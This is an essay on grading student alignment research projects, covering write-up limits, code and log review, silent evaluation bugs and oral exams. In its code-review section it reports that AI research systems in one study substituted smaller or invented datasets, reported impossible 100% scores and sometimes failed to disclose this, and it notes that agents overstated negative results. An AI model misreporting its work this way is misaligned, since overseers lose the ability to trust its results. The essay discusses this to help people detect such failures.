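A strict length limit helps both students and graders. Supervisors in the Tilburg study gave slightly higher grades to longer theses, and a limit removes any reward for padding. It also makes students decide which result matters most. Harvard's 5 to 10 pages and Stanford's 4 to 6 leave room to explain the method properly, but a teaching assistant with 30 projects would have between 120 and 300 pages to read. With a one-page summary and an unlimited appendix, the assistant can mark the page and use the appendix only to check it. Students might leave out a detail that changes how the result looks, so the template requires them to list every setting that differed between the models.

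Limiting hours, as Nanda does, is fairer in principle to students with jobs or families. But a course can't easily enforce the limit, and a student with an AI agent can run far more experiments in 12 hours than a student without one.

Public posting can bring in readers who know more than the grader. A reader's objection brought the ARENA group's missing comparison to light. But a public audience also rewards exciting results, and Nanda warns researchers not to overclaim "for clicks". If students post before they get their marks, they have a reason to make a null result sound more interesting than it is. It seems better to mark the write-up first, let students correct it, and make posting optional. Some projects shouldn't go online in full because they include harmful training data or models that give dangerous advice.

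Peer review is more directly useful for grading. Each AA228V student writes one-page reviews of two randomly assigned reports, which are passed on anonymously to the students who wrote them. The reviews count for 5% of the grade, as much as the proposal, and staff mark them for quality and constructiveness. Stanford's CS 120 gives 10% for a similar pair. AA228V's reviews were due a week after the final reports, so they could alert a grader to a missing control but came too late for students to improve their work. Reviewing drafts instead would give students time to run that control. Peer reviews are better for finding possible faults than for setting marks, because reviewers may be kind to friends or miss the same problems their classmates missed.

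### Does polished prose still show understanding?

A clear, well-organised report used to be some evidence that the writer understood the experiment, because it was hard to write one without that understanding. A language model can now produce one from a folder of results, and researchers use such tools widely. NeurIPS ran the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a passage contains AI-generated text. Pangram flagged every passage in 273 of them (28.2%). NeurIPS treats that score as a sign of substantial AI use in many parts of a paper, not as proof that AI wrote all of it.

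*An Analysis of AI-Generated Content* applied this method to submissions to a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, a subject closer to alignment coursework. It also found more AI-generated writing over successive editions, although the best papers were still mostly human-written. This might suggest that graders could use machine-like prose as a warning sign of weak research.

An AI-text detector's score would be a poor basis for grading a write-up. The detector Pangram flagged at least one answer as AI-generated for 37% of the 2,104 MATS applicants whose text it checked, according to MATS's unsigned analysis *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*. Mentors later ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their research choices was flagged, against 9.7% of those whose explanation had no AI text detected. But the detector's results were of little use for predicting individual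 outcomes. If you compared a ranked applicant with an unranked one, the ranked applicant would have the less AI-like text about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. The analysis can't separate a penalty for AI writing from the effect of weaker content. It also warns that the detector can wrongly flag people who use AI only to edit their English, especially if it isn't their first language. A course that took marks off for a high score would therefore sometimes penalize these students for honest work.

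MATS's general rules bar applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allows it, and MATS may disqualify those who do. Nanda encourages applicants to use them in his MATS research task. Either policy can make sense, depending on what the assessor wants to measure. Assessors who want to know whether students can run an experiment and judge the result can allow AI help and grade the claims, but they need to watch students write if they want to test writing.

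The objection therefore holds for style, and a course should give only a few marks for style, enough to encourage students to write clearly enough for their classmates to follow. It applies less to content. The first summary is fluent but gives a grader almost nothing to check, and its faults are the same whether a student or a chatbot wrote it. The second contains counts, run numbers and a specific doubt about the judge, which a grader can compare with the log.

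An agent with access to that log could also write the second summary. There is currently a small reason to credit students for the summary's caution, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested overstated their negative results. Newer models may well stop making that mistake. A sound write-up would then still show that the project's conclusion was justified, but it would be no evidence that the students could have reached it themselves.

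## What does reviewing the code add?

A careful write-up can describe an experiment that the students didn't run. They may believe they tested a model trained on harmful advice and benign examples when their script tested something else. To catch this, a grader has to compare the write-up with the code and its saved outputs.

A grader reviews code to check whether it supports the project's claim, whereas software teams review it partly to keep it readable and easy to change. A messy notebook with duplicated functions can still support the claim, but an evaluation script that loads the wrong model doesn't, however tidy and well documented the repository is. A course can still give a few marks for readability, because graders can't check code they can't follow.

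Even published code often fails to match its paper. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches from 72 papers, mostly in AI. One paper described adjusting a layer of a model with two learned values, but the code first squeezed both values into the range 0 to 1. The best of 22 language models found only 46.7% of these mismatches, though newer models may find more. The models did worst when the code contained an important step that the paper never mentioned, since a reader of the paper wouldn't know to look for it. The mismatches they did report were usually real. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 94.1% of one model's additional findings were correct. A grader could therefore use a model to suggest places to look, but shouldn't assume the code matches the write-up just because the model finds no mismatches.

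Code is most useful when the grader also has the logs. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave an AI auditor research projects produced by AI systems, half of which contained a particular flaw. The auditor classified 51% correctly when it saw only each project's paper, about as well as guessing, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Even then, it flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the flaws themselves, and they didn't test human graders or student work.

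### A 20-minute review

The procedure below hasn't been tested in a course. It assumes that students hand in every model answer, the judge's scores and a list of runs.

The grader spends the first five minutes regenerating the main result. One command should read the saved scores and print 40 out of 200 for the first model and 34 out of 200 for the second. This needs no graphics card, because the models have already produced their answers. A different number may mean the students changed a threshold late or copied a number from an older run. If the command crashes, the grader should ask the students to fix it before drawing any conclusion, since the cause may be a missing software package rather than a problem with the experiment.

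The grader spends the next five minutes tracing one number from a raw model answer to the plot. They pick one of the 34 misaligned answers and find the exact text sent to the model, the full reply, the judge's two scores, the row in the results file and the bar in the graph. They can also usefully trace an answer for which the judge returned no usable score. If the script replaces a missing alignment score with zero, a good answer can count as misaligned. If it drops the answer, the rate is no longer out of 200.

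The grader spends about six minutes on a test with a known answer. The simplest is to score the untuned model on the same questions. Developers train released chat models to avoid harmful answers, so its rate of misaligned answers should be far below 20%. If it is also near 20%, the fine-tuning probably didn't cause the misaligned answers, and the grader should check the questions and the judge.

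A known upper limit works the same way. Luo and colleagues gave AI systems a classification task and flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. One system reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had been using smaller or invented datasets in place of the full one, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. A grader who knew the limit could have questioned those results without reading any code.

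The grader spends the last four minutes checking for unreported runs by counting the saved result folders and looking for any missing from the students' list. When Luo and colleagues tested for selective reporting, the auditor caught 32% of the affected projects from the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code.

A failed check shouldn't cost marks automatically, since the students may have found the fault themselves and limited their claim.

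### Errors that run without warning

A crash is easy to notice. The errors in this table let a script finish and print a believable percentage.

| Error | What it can do in the example project | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | The second model repeats safe answers it has memorised, so benign data seems to work | Search the training file for every test question |
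| Wrong chat template | Answers become incoherent and stop counting as misaligned | Print the exact text sent to each model and compare the numbers of incoherent answers |
| A judge that misreads refusals | Harmless refusals count as misaligned, or harmful answers that open with an apology count as safe | Read the refusals from both models |
| A fine-tune that never loaded | Both models behave like the untuned one | Ask each model questions from its own training data |

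The first error can happen by accident if students take their benign examples from the same public collection as their test questions. An exact search will find copied questions but miss reworded ones, so the grader should also read a few benign examples. Access to the code and logs helped Luo and colleagues' auditor most on leaks of this kind, raising its accuracy from 45.5% to 80%.

A chat template is the format that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Using a different format from the one a model was trained on usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation", according to *Chat Templates* (2023), a guide from Hugging Face, whose software many students use to run open models. The mistake can be as small as forgetting a flag, because users of lm-evaluation-harness, a common testing tool, have to turn the template on separately, as the tool's own *Chat Templates* explains.

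Suppose only the second model gets the wrong template, which makes 40% of its answers incoherent. If benign data had no effect, the model would have given 40 misaligned answers with the correct template, the same number as the first model. With the wrong template, about 16 of those would fall below the coherence threshold, leaving 24. The misalignment rate would drop from 20% to 12%, and the students would attribute the drop to the benign data when a formatting mistake had caused it.

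A judge that counts refusals as misaligned, for example by treating "I can't help with that" as a cruel reply to someone in need, could hide a real benefit. If 10 of the first model's 40 misaligned answers were refusals, its true rate would be 15%. If the benign examples had taught the second model to refuse more often, perhaps 30 of its 34 would be refusals, and its true rate would be 2%. The students would still see rates of 20% and 17%.

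### How a missing fine-tune creates a false null

Students on a small budget often fine-tune with LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the original tables of weights, the tuned model uses

W + (α/r) × BA,

where A and B are two much smaller tables and α/r is a fixed scaling factor. By default B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero too, and a new adapter changes nothing until training begins. Hugging Face's *LoRA* calls this starting state a "no-op".

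After training, the evaluation script has to load the saved adapter. According to Hugging Face's *Troubleshooting*, a common error is to call `get_peft_model()`, which attaches a new adapter, instead of `PeftModel.from_pretrained()`, which loads the trained one. The script then tests the untuned model, and its results are mistaken for the tuned model's.

Suppose that benign data actually cuts the misaligned rate from 20% to 5%, and that the students train both models properly but make this loading error with each. If the untuned model gives one misaligned answer in 200, both tests will find a rate of about 0.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated with a method suited to small counts, runs from about −2.3 to 2.3 points. This is much narrower than the example project's interval of −4.6 to 10.6, and it would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. The error makes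 the result look like an informative null, and collecting more answers would make it look more convincing.

The first model hardly misbehaves either, which is the clue. Students who expected it to misbehave 20% of the time would probably investigate, but students testing a new model might conclude that it resists emergent misalignment.

This error could explain the example project's 20% and 17% only if the untuned model also scores near 20%, which nobody can rule out without a baseline. A related mistake fits the figures better. If the script loaded the first model's adapter both times, the students measured one model twice, and a gap of at least 3 points would appear by chance nearly half the time. The training log would still correctly show 4,000 examples for one model and 4,200 for the other, because the mistake happened after training.

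Checking the adapter's status isn't enough, because the library can list an adapter as enabled and active even if it is newly created and untrained, as in the troubleshooting guide's sample output. Students may also miss the warning that missing adapter weights can trigger. The guide describes a similar-looking message as usually harmless, so they can easily learn to ignore both.

Testing the models' behaviour is safer. The grader can turn off random sampling and ask each model five medical questions from the fine-tuning data. Both tuned models should give at least some of the bad advice they learned, and the untuned model shouldn't. If the two tuned models give identical answers to every question, the script has probably loaded the same weights twice.

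### Code review in two beginners' courses

Two recent studies tried code review with students who could use AI tools. *Combating Harms of Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory Python course with 96 students at Utah State University in autumn 2025. The course allowed AI tools, which earlier editions had banned. After each weekly assignment, students had to explain their program to a trained teaching assistant in a 15-minute review. The review counted for 70% of the assignment mark and the code for 30%, and students who missed the review got zero for both.

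The students sat the same two multiple-choice exams as the classes of 2023 and 2024. They averaged 86.6% on the first exam, against 84.5% and 84.2% in the earlier years, and 84.7% on the second, against 84.9% and 83.0%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Based on the study's test statistics, the 95% interval for the change from 2023 on the second exam is about −3.0 to 2.7 points, so a large fall in scores is unlikely. Students pasted in 68.1% of the characters in their assignments, up from 61.0% in 2024, with no detectable change in the time they spent.

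Fowles and colleagues conclude that the reviews seem to reduce the harm from AI tools. The exam results are encouraging, but the reviews may not be the reason, because the course also changed its AI policy and moved its lectures to videos watched before class in the same semester, and there was no control group. In the survey, 90% of students said that the reviews motivated them to understand their code, but 31 of the 92 who answered a question about what they disliked complained that some assistants were harsher or asked harder questions than others. The reviews also take a lot of staff time. For 96 students, they come to 24 hours a week, or just over two hours for each of the 11 assistants, if every review finishes on time, and 13 students said that some ran over.

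*Fostering Comprehension in Introductory Programming through Code Reviews and Verbal Explanations* (Dillon, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 students in one section of an introductory Java course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, in autumn 2024. For one assignment, students had ChatGPT write a program and reviewed it in writing. For the next, they wrote their own program, had ChatGPT write another, and recorded themselves examining both. The final project included a recorded line-by-line explanation worth 30% of the project mark.

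Half the class earned full marks on each of the two assignments, with averages of 84.78 and 82.50. In the final project, the grader found no problems with anyone's spoken explanation, although some programs didn't do what the students intended. The researchers suggest that understanding improved over the semester, but the tasks also changed and there was no control group. Only 16 students answered the final survey questions about ChatGPT.

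The researchers also claim, without having tested it, that students can't fake understanding in a recording. A student could read out an explanation written by ChatGPT, and nobody could interrupt with a question. If every explanation is satisfactory, the mark also doesn't distinguish students who understand their code well from those who barely follow it.

Both studies concern beginners' programs, where the assignment defines what the code should do. Neither asked anyone to decide whether code supported a research claim. They show that short reviews can run throughout a semester and that these reviews need careful staff training. Dillon and colleagues' exercise of reviewing a program written by ChatGPT might adapt well to alignment courses. Staff could plant one of the silent errors above in an evaluation script and ask students to find it before they start their own projects.

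### Which checklist items suit a class?

Conferences use reproducibility checklists to encourage researchers to share runnable code. A grader learns little from a tick beside "code available", though, because the mismatches that Baumgärtner and Gurevych found were all in code that anyone could download. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences also require full logs for research that AI systems carried out. The same requirement suits a class where students use AI agents, and logs help in grading other students' projects too.

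A class checklist works best if each item asks for a file or a command the grader can open.

| Item | What students provide | What the grader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training and test files, with the number of examples in each | Whether the two overlap, and whether the benign examples are there |
| Models | The exact base model, and the adapter used for each result | Whether the script loads the adapter that the write-up names |
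| Settings | The saved settings for each run and the software versions | Whether anything differs besides the benign data |
| Evaluation | The text sent to the models, the judge's instructions, and every answer with its scores | Whether the template and thresholds match the write-up |
| Headline figure | One command that recalculates it | Whether the numbers match |

Software versions can affect results. An older version of Hugging Face's adapter library may reject a setting saved by a newer one. Users can delete the setting to make the adapter load, but Hugging Face warns that the results will be wrong unless the setting had its default value.

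Other common requirements suit a class less well. Students rarely need to package their whole computing environment. Graders shouldn't expect newly generated answers to match the old ones word for word, since random sampling and rounding can change them, but rates recalculated from saved scores should match exactly.

### What can commit history prove?

Many students keep their code in Git, a program that records its history as a series of saved snapshots called commits, each with a name, a date and a short message. This history is most useful for showing the order in which students made decisions. If they saved their scores on Monday and raised the misalignment threshold from 30 to 40 in a commit on Tuesday, the grader has good reason to ask why. An early commit containing the analysis plan also supports a claim that the students wrote it before seeing the results.

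The commit history is poor evidence of who did the work. The name on a commit is just a setting on the computer, and two students working together may make every commit from one laptop. Students can also change the dates or rewrite the history before submitting it, and an AI agent can produce a long series of small, plausible commits. A single huge commit on the last night might mean that someone else wrote the project, or that the students worked in a notebook and forgot to commit. Regular uploads to a course server make backdating harder, because the server can record when each version arrived.

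Even a log of every keystroke and paste leaves the same doubt. Fowles and colleagues kept such a log, but the software couldn't identify whether pasted text came from an AI tool or somewhere else. Exam scores also didn't fall in 2025, when students pasted more, so a grader shouldn't treat pasted code as proof that a student doesn't understand it.

If the number of commits counted towards the grade, students would only learn to split their work into smaller pieces. Comments on the changes are more informative. In a trust and safety course at Stanford, teams of four or five have to use pull requests, where one person proposes a change and others review it before it is merged into the main code. A comment such as "does this load the second adapter?", followed by a fix, is decent evidence that someone on the team was checking the experiment.

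### When retraining costs too much

A grader with 30 projects can't retrain every model, but most of the 20-minute review doesn't require it. The grader can use saved answers to recalculate the rates, trace a result and compare the runs, but not to verify that the answers came from the model the students named.

So that the grader can check that, students can hand in their adapters, which are small. Hugging Face's *Load adapters with 🤗 PEFT* describes an adapter of about 6 MB for a model whose full weights are about 700 MB. The grader attaches the adapter to the same base model and generates 20 new answers to the general questions. If the true misaligned rate is 20% and the answers are independent, there is only about a 1% chance that none of the 20 will be misaligned, so that result would be a strong reason to investigate. A sample this small can reveal an adapter that does nothing, but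 it can't distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 17%.

If the training log doesn't record the number of examples, the grader can work it out from the number of steps. At eight examples per step, one pass through 4,000 examples takes 500 steps, and one through 4,200 takes 525. The grader can also run the training script on a few examples to see whether it changes the model's behaviour. This shows that the script works now, but not that it produced the submitted adapter.

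Some students fine-tune through a company's paid service and never receive the weights. They can submit the service's job record and the training file, and give the grader temporary access to the model if the service allows it. If a course has the budget to retrain one or two models, staff could pick the projects at random and announce this at the start, so every group has a reason to keep its training script working. If a retrained model's rate differs from the reported one, the grader should allow for the usual variation between seeds before treating the difference as a fault.

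## How can a conversation show that students understand what they built?

Either student in the example project could hand in working code, a full log and a careful write-up without knowing why the script checks each answer's coherence. An oral check is a short conversation in which a student explains and defends submitted work. The examiner can ask about the coherence check and follow up if the answer is vague.

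One workable format for a class of 60 is a 15-minute conversation between each student and one examiner, who asks five questions with the code open on a shared screen. It should take place within a few days of the deadline, before students forget the details. Fowles and colleagues allowed 48 hours for their weekly code reviews. Nobody has tested this format on alignment projects. The evidence for its parts comes from programming, engineering and business courses, and is mostly teachers' reports on formats they had just tried, with no comparison group.

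### Writing the questions

A good question is easy for someone who ran the experiment but hard to answer from the assignment alone. Staff working with Sarne and colleagues removed about 15% of the topics their system had generated, including any that students could answer from the instructions. "What is emergent misalignment?" would be removed for that reason. Each question below depends on something in the students' own files.

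| Type | Question | A full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain this line | "This line needs a coherence score above 50. What happens to an answer with 20 for alignment and 40 for coherence?" | It doesn't count as misaligned, but it stays in the total of 200. Incoherence may mean that training damaged the model's abilities, which isn't what the students set out to measure. |
| Predict what changes | "Suppose you had collected 800 answers from each model instead of 200, and found the same rates. What would happen to your interval?" | It would be about half as wide, from −0.8 to 6.8 points. It would still describe only these two models, because the students trained each one once. |
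| Defend this choice | "Why did you add the harmless examples instead of swapping them for harmful ones?" | Both models then see the same amount of harmful advice. The drawback is that the second model trains on more data, which could change its rate too. |
| Make a small change now | "Make the script divide by the number of coherent answers instead of by 200. Before you run it, will the rate go up or down?" | It can't go down, because the count of misaligned answers stays the same and the total can only shrink. The student then edits the line and runs it. |

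The last question uses saved scores, so the new rate appears within seconds. If 20 of the first model's answers were incoherent, the rate would rise from 20% to about 22%. The examiner should try the edit beforehand, because a change that looks small can take up the whole conversation. The fifth question can be of any type. Alternatively, the examiner can show the student a short script with a planted fault, such as one that loads the first model's adapter twice, and ask what is wrong.

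*Code Interviews* (Kannam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports on several kinds of interview question tried over two quarters in 2024 in a University of Washington data programming course that usually enrols more than 200 students. In the winter, groups of three or four discussed their code, and a student earned full credit by making two substantial contributions. Teaching assistants gave the top mark in 76% of interviews and the second-highest in the rest. In the spring, they asked specific questions, such as what the program does with a particular input or where the bug is in a sample solution. The top mark then went to 30%, the second to 63% and the third to 7%. Specific questions probably separated students better, but the students and the marking also changed, and nobody compared the marks with another measure of understanding.

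The spring interviews lasted five minutes. The staff began with three questions per interview, found that everyone felt rushed, and cut the number to two and finally to one. Writing code for a new problem took the longest, even though students only had to adapt a small part of their homework.

Examiners also need to know what to say when a student gets stuck. *The Conversational Exam* (Barba and Stegner, 2026) describes an exam at George Washington University in which 58 engineering students wrote code live and explained it as they typed. For each of 60 questions, the staff prepared a one-page sheet with the solution, a hint, a harder follow-up and a simpler version. For the small change in the table, the hint might be "what number does the script divide by now?" and the simpler version "how many of the 200 answers were coherent?". The harder follow-up might be "could this change make the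 second model look worse than the first?". It could, if the second model gave many more incoherent answers. For example, with 190 coherent answers from the first model and 150 from the second, the rates would be 21% and 23%.

Between prepared questions, the examiner needs only neutral prompts. *Removing the Competition from Introductory Competitive Programming* (2026) suggests "Why?" and "What happens next?", which get students to explain more without hinting at the answer. Students in that course explain their solutions without looking at the code, which seems reasonable for one short program but would mostly test memory in a project with a dozen files.

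### Marking the answers

The examiner can score each answer from 0 to 3.

| Mark | The answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is none, or it contradicts the code or the results even after a hint |
| 1 | It would be true of almost any project, or the student could only manage the simpler version |
| 2 | It is right about what happens in this project, but the reason is missing or wrong |
| 3 | It is right, and gives a reason specific to this project |

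One hint needn't lower the mark, since the student may have misunderstood the question. A student who describes the right edit but can't get it to run should get a 2. Sarne and colleagues' AI examiner made the same distinction between what the code does and why it does it. It scored answers from 1 to 5, and forgetting a variable's name could not lower a score below 4. It also rated separately whether the student seemed to have written the code, and that rating went to staff without affecting the grade. Rating understanding and authorship separately matters wherever students may use AI tools, because a student who can explain every line that an agent wrote understands the code.

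*Use of Oral Exams* (Brown and Jayakumar, 2026) describes a numerical methods course for 53 engineering students at Ohio State University in which the wording of the rubric levels caused trouble. Students had a week to solve three problems at home. Each then had about eight minutes with an examiner, who picked one of the problems at random and asked the student to explain it in plain language, say how they knew the result was reasonable, and modify the code. For the first exam, full marks for the explanation required a "deep/robust understanding". The staff found this too vague to recognise in practice, so for the second exam they asked for an explanation that was correct, complete but concise, and in simple terms.

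The examiners on the first exam also differed in severity. The staff had assigned students to examiners at random, but the instructor gave much lower marks than the two teaching assistants (p = 0.000016). The staff then raised the marks of the instructor's students until the averages matched. This was fair to those students as a group but couldn't correct a mistaken judgement about any one of them. Brown and Jayakumar don't report whether the clearer rubric brought the examiners' marks closer together.

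Examiners should write down each mark and a few words of the answer before asking the next question. Otherwise they have no record to consult when a student disputes the result. In Sarne and colleagues' course, where staff could reread every typed answer, five students appealed against their oral mark and all five won.

### How many questions are enough?

A student can be lucky with a few questions. In a simple model, a student knows a certain share of the project, each question is an independent draw from it, and a 2 or 3 on the scale above counts as correct. With five questions, a student who knows half the project is equally likely to produce any of 32 patterns of right and wrong answers. Five of those patterns have exactly four right answers and one has five, so if the pass mark is four, the chance of passing is 6/32, or 19%. For a student who knows 90%, the chance is

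0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.59 + 0.33 = 0.92.

| To pass | Knows 50% | Knows 70% | Knows 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 50% | 78% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 53% | 92% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 38% | 93% |

Going from three questions to five greatly changes the weakest students' chances. Ten would be better still, but a 15-minute check would then allow only 90 seconds for each, with no time for a hint or a follow-up. Barba and Stegner allowed two minutes for an easier question and three for a harder one, so 15 minutes is enough for about five questions.

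Students who know their projects well can also fail by bad luck. In a class of 60 who each know 90% of their project, about five would fail the five-question version. If those who fail can retake it with new questions, fewer than one in a hundred students this well prepared would fail twice. But a second attempt also raises the half-prepared student's chance of passing from 19% to 34%. Retakes in Sarne and colleagues' course show the same problem. The last score was higher than the first in 45 of 58 cases, and the median gain was 11 points. Some students may have learned more between attempts, but those who asked for a retake had often had a bad day the first time, so their scores would tend to rise anyway.

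If the questions overlap, the model overstates how well they test understanding. For example, when four of the five are about the training data, the student who prepared it can pass without understanding how the judge works. The examiner can reduce this risk by asking about different parts of the project, including the data, the training, the scoring and the conclusion.

Real scores vary a good deal between conversations. Among 212 students who took two of Sarne and colleagues' three-question exams, the two scores correlated at only 0.31. Sarne and colleagues cite a similar correlation, 0.34, between two five-minute oral exams that human staff gave in a course of 628 students. Each student's two three-question exams covered different assignments, so some students may have understood one program better than the other. Even so, a single short conversation is a weak basis for a large part of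 a grade.

### Finding the staff time

At 15 minutes per student plus five for changeover, examining 60 students takes 20 hours, or 10 hours each if two examiners split the work. Five minutes for changeover is realistic. In the course of 628 students, the exams took about 180 staff hours, or 8.6 minutes for each five-minute exam.

*‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’* (Gecker, 2026) describes how two other courses, both at Cornell University, make time for these conversations. Chris Schaffer, who teaches biomedical engineering, has each of his 70 students defend their written problem sets for 20 minutes, several times a semester. In the other engineering course, the professor gives each of 180 students a four-minute mock interview.

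| Course | What each student gets | Staff time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell, 70 students | 20 minutes alone with an examiner | About 23 hours |
| Cornell, 180 students | A four-minute interview | 12 hours |
| Barba and Stegner, 58 students | Two questions, in a half-hour session with four or five classmates | 15 hours |
| Brown and Jayakumar, 53 students | Three questions in about eight minutes | About 7 hours |
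| Kannam and colleagues, each section of 30 | One to three questions in five minutes | 2.5 hours |

The figures for Cornell and for Brown and Jayakumar leave out changeovers between students. Barba and Stegner needed only 10 sessions over two days, but each session required three members of staff, so each student took up about 15 minutes of staff time for about five minutes of questions. Their questions also covered general course skills. In an alignment course, five classmates would have to sit through questions about projects they had never seen.

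Four-minute interviews take little staff time, but they allow only one or two questions. If passing depends on a single question, a student who understands half the project has a 50% chance of passing.

Schaffer and his teaching assistants make time for the 20-minute defences by no longer marking the written problem sets. Gecker quotes students who came to like the arrangement, but reports no data on what they learned or whether the examiners agreed. Dropping all written marking would suit alignment projects less well, because a grader needs the write-up to judge whether the claim fits the data. A course could drop the long written comments instead. If 60 students work in pairs and each of the 30 reports would normally get 40 minutes of comments, dropping the comments saves 20 hours, exactly the time the oral checks take. Students would still need some feedback, and the last two minutes of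 the conversation are a good time for it. Some of Kannam and colleagues' students were disappointed that their interviews tested them without telling them how to improve.

Another way to save time is to examine only some of the students. MIT's *Designing Programming Courses in the AI Era* suggests oral exams as a random audit, though it offers no data on how well this works. Checking 15 students out of 60 takes five hours instead of 20, but a student who understands nothing has a 75% chance of not being checked. If the course draws 15 names at random for each of four assignments, 68% of students will be checked at least once. *Removing the Competition from Introductory Competitive Programming* describes a fairer rule, which selects students at random but ensures that each has at least one interview. Staff should keep a few places for repeat checks, or students who have been interviewed will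 know they won't be checked again.

*The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) proposes concentrating interviews on key assignments or higher-risk students. Focusing on key assignments is sensible, but choosing students by suspicion is riskier, especially if the suspicion comes from an AI-text detector. Interviewing only a sample of students works poorly for a single final project, since most of the class would have no oral mark. It works better for homework, where the possibility of a check gives everyone a reason to understand what they submit.

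### Can an AI system ask the questions?

*AI-Driven Oral Examinations for Code Assessment* (Tregubov and Traore, 2026), a talk at the computing education conference SIGCSE, described a tool that questions students about their own code in a typed chat and adapts to their answers. The talk's abstract gives no results. Two other systems have published trials, but neither trial shows that an AI examiner's marks match a careful human's.

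*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes how a voice agent conducted the final exam in a New York University course on AI products, for 36 students in one semester and 37 in the next. The agent asked each student about their project and then about a case from the course. Exams averaged 22 minutes in the first semester and 30 in the second. Three language models scored each transcript separately, then scored it again after reading one another's reasoning. Grading cost less than a dollar per exam, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the speaking time.

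The first version had faults that a human examiner could easily share. The agent asked two or more questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, and it interrupted with "Are you there?" after five seconds of silence. When told to pick one of eight cases at random, it chose the same one in six of its first seven exams, so later students could have guessed what to prepare. Using ordinary code to draw the case fixed this, and an automatic check on each turn reduced the share with multiple questions to 11%. Human examiners can draw questions from a shuffled pile instead of choosing them on the spot.

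In the first semester, all three models gave the same score in 29% of cases before seeing one another's reasoning and in 74% afterwards. The higher agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the models had read each other's arguments. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 first-semester exams. The instructor's marks were close to those of the most lenient model, but after reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call this comparison informal and don't claim that the grades are as valid as those from a well-run human oral exam. The agent had only a summary of each project, so it couldn't have asked about a line of code.

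Sarne and colleagues' system read each student's submission before asking three questions in 16 minutes. Model use cost at most $1.37 per sitting. The teaching assistant estimated that the system took 80 hours to build and 40 to run, whereas a human would have needed about 146 hours to examine the same 546 sittings. Building such a system would make no sense for a single round of 60 students, which takes 20 hours by hand. An automated mistake can also affect a whole class. The part of the system that graded the code took marks off 148 of 216 submissions for a fault in a file the staff had supplied, and the staff had to correct all 148 grades. Something similar could easily happen in an alignment course that gives every group the same starter script.

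AI examiners look more useful for practice, where a bad question doesn't lower anyone's marks. Barba and Stegner had students rehearse in pairs with Google's Gemini before the exam, but didn't measure whether it helped.

### Anxious students

Oral exams make many students nervous. After the first NYU exam, 83% of the 30 students who answered a survey said it was more stressful than a written one. In the second semester, the figure was 63% of 32 respondents. By then the staff had made the agent ask several questions at once less often. They had also replaced its voice, which was cloned from a professor's and which students had called aggressive. Because several things changed at once, the survey can't show which of them helped.

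Practice is the most common remedy for stress, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) summarises earlier studies by Reckinger and Reckinger, who ran oral exams in computing courses with hundreds of students. They found that stress fell after students' first exam and that the experience was positive across demographic groups. At NYU, though, all nine respondents who had taken an oral exam before found the AI version more stressful than a written exam. This is a very small sample, and the respondents were comparing the AI version with written exams, not with their earlier oral exams. Kannam and colleagues cite another computing study in which women, Black and Hispanic students, and some groups of first-generation students reported more stress before oral exams than their classmates.

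Brown and Jayakumar built practice for the exam into the weekly labs. Before leaving, each student briefly explained part of their work and earned a mark just for doing so. For instance, after calculating the work needed to inflate a balloon, students had to say why 7 joules was a reasonable answer and 700 wasn't. They knew the form of the exam questions two weeks ahead and saw the staff act out a strong and a weak performance. Most comments about the exam on an informal feedback form were positive, but the staff didn't measure anxiety.

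An alignment course could copy this with little extra work by asking each student one question about their code during ordinary lab sessions. The examiner can also start the real check with an easy question that carries no marks, such as what the student found. Carolyn Aslan, who trains Cornell staff in oral exams, recommends starting with something easy and explaining the format clearly beforehand. If a student becomes too distressed to continue, the examiner should stop and arrange another time. Sarne and colleagues' system had a rule for this, but none of the 546 sittings triggered it.

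Group interviews calm some students and worry others. Some of Kannam and colleagues' students liked having a partner, but one group said the interview felt like a competition because whoever answered first had a better chance of earning marks.

### Second-language speakers and disabled students

A student may know why the script uses a coherence threshold but need half a minute to say so in English. One international student at NYU said the hard part was "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". About 40% of the students in Kannam and colleagues' course were still learning English, and the teaching assistants noticed that some struggled with the language of the questions. The staff reworded the coding questions to highlight how each one differed from the homework, so there was less to read. They didn't report whether scores changed.

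Other courses have added text to spoken exams or used it instead of speech. Ipeirotis and Rizakos added a live transcript so that students could see what the system had heard. Sarne and colleagues' students typed their answers and could choose Hebrew or English, and 22 of the 247 used English at least once. Neither team tested whether its change made marks fairer. In a face-to-face check, the examiner can show each question in writing, let students point at the code or sketch a graph, and give them time to think. NYU staff raised the silence their agent allowed from 5 seconds to 15, but it still interrupted students who were thinking, and they now plan to use 30.

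A rubric can undo these efforts. Brown and Jayakumar's rubric gave marks for concise explanations and for looking at notes only sparingly. A student who prepares a page of English vocabulary could lose marks for both, even if they understand the work well. Neither fluency nor the use of notes affects the mark on the 0–3 scale above.

Disabled students may need more time, a different format or both. A student with a stutter or slower processing speed can understand a project thoroughly and still answer fewer questions in 15 minutes. Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend adjustable pacing, an ungraded trial run and a text version for students who can't use speech, most of which they haven't yet built. However, some students with anxiety-related accommodations told them that the AI examiner was less stressful than a typical exam.

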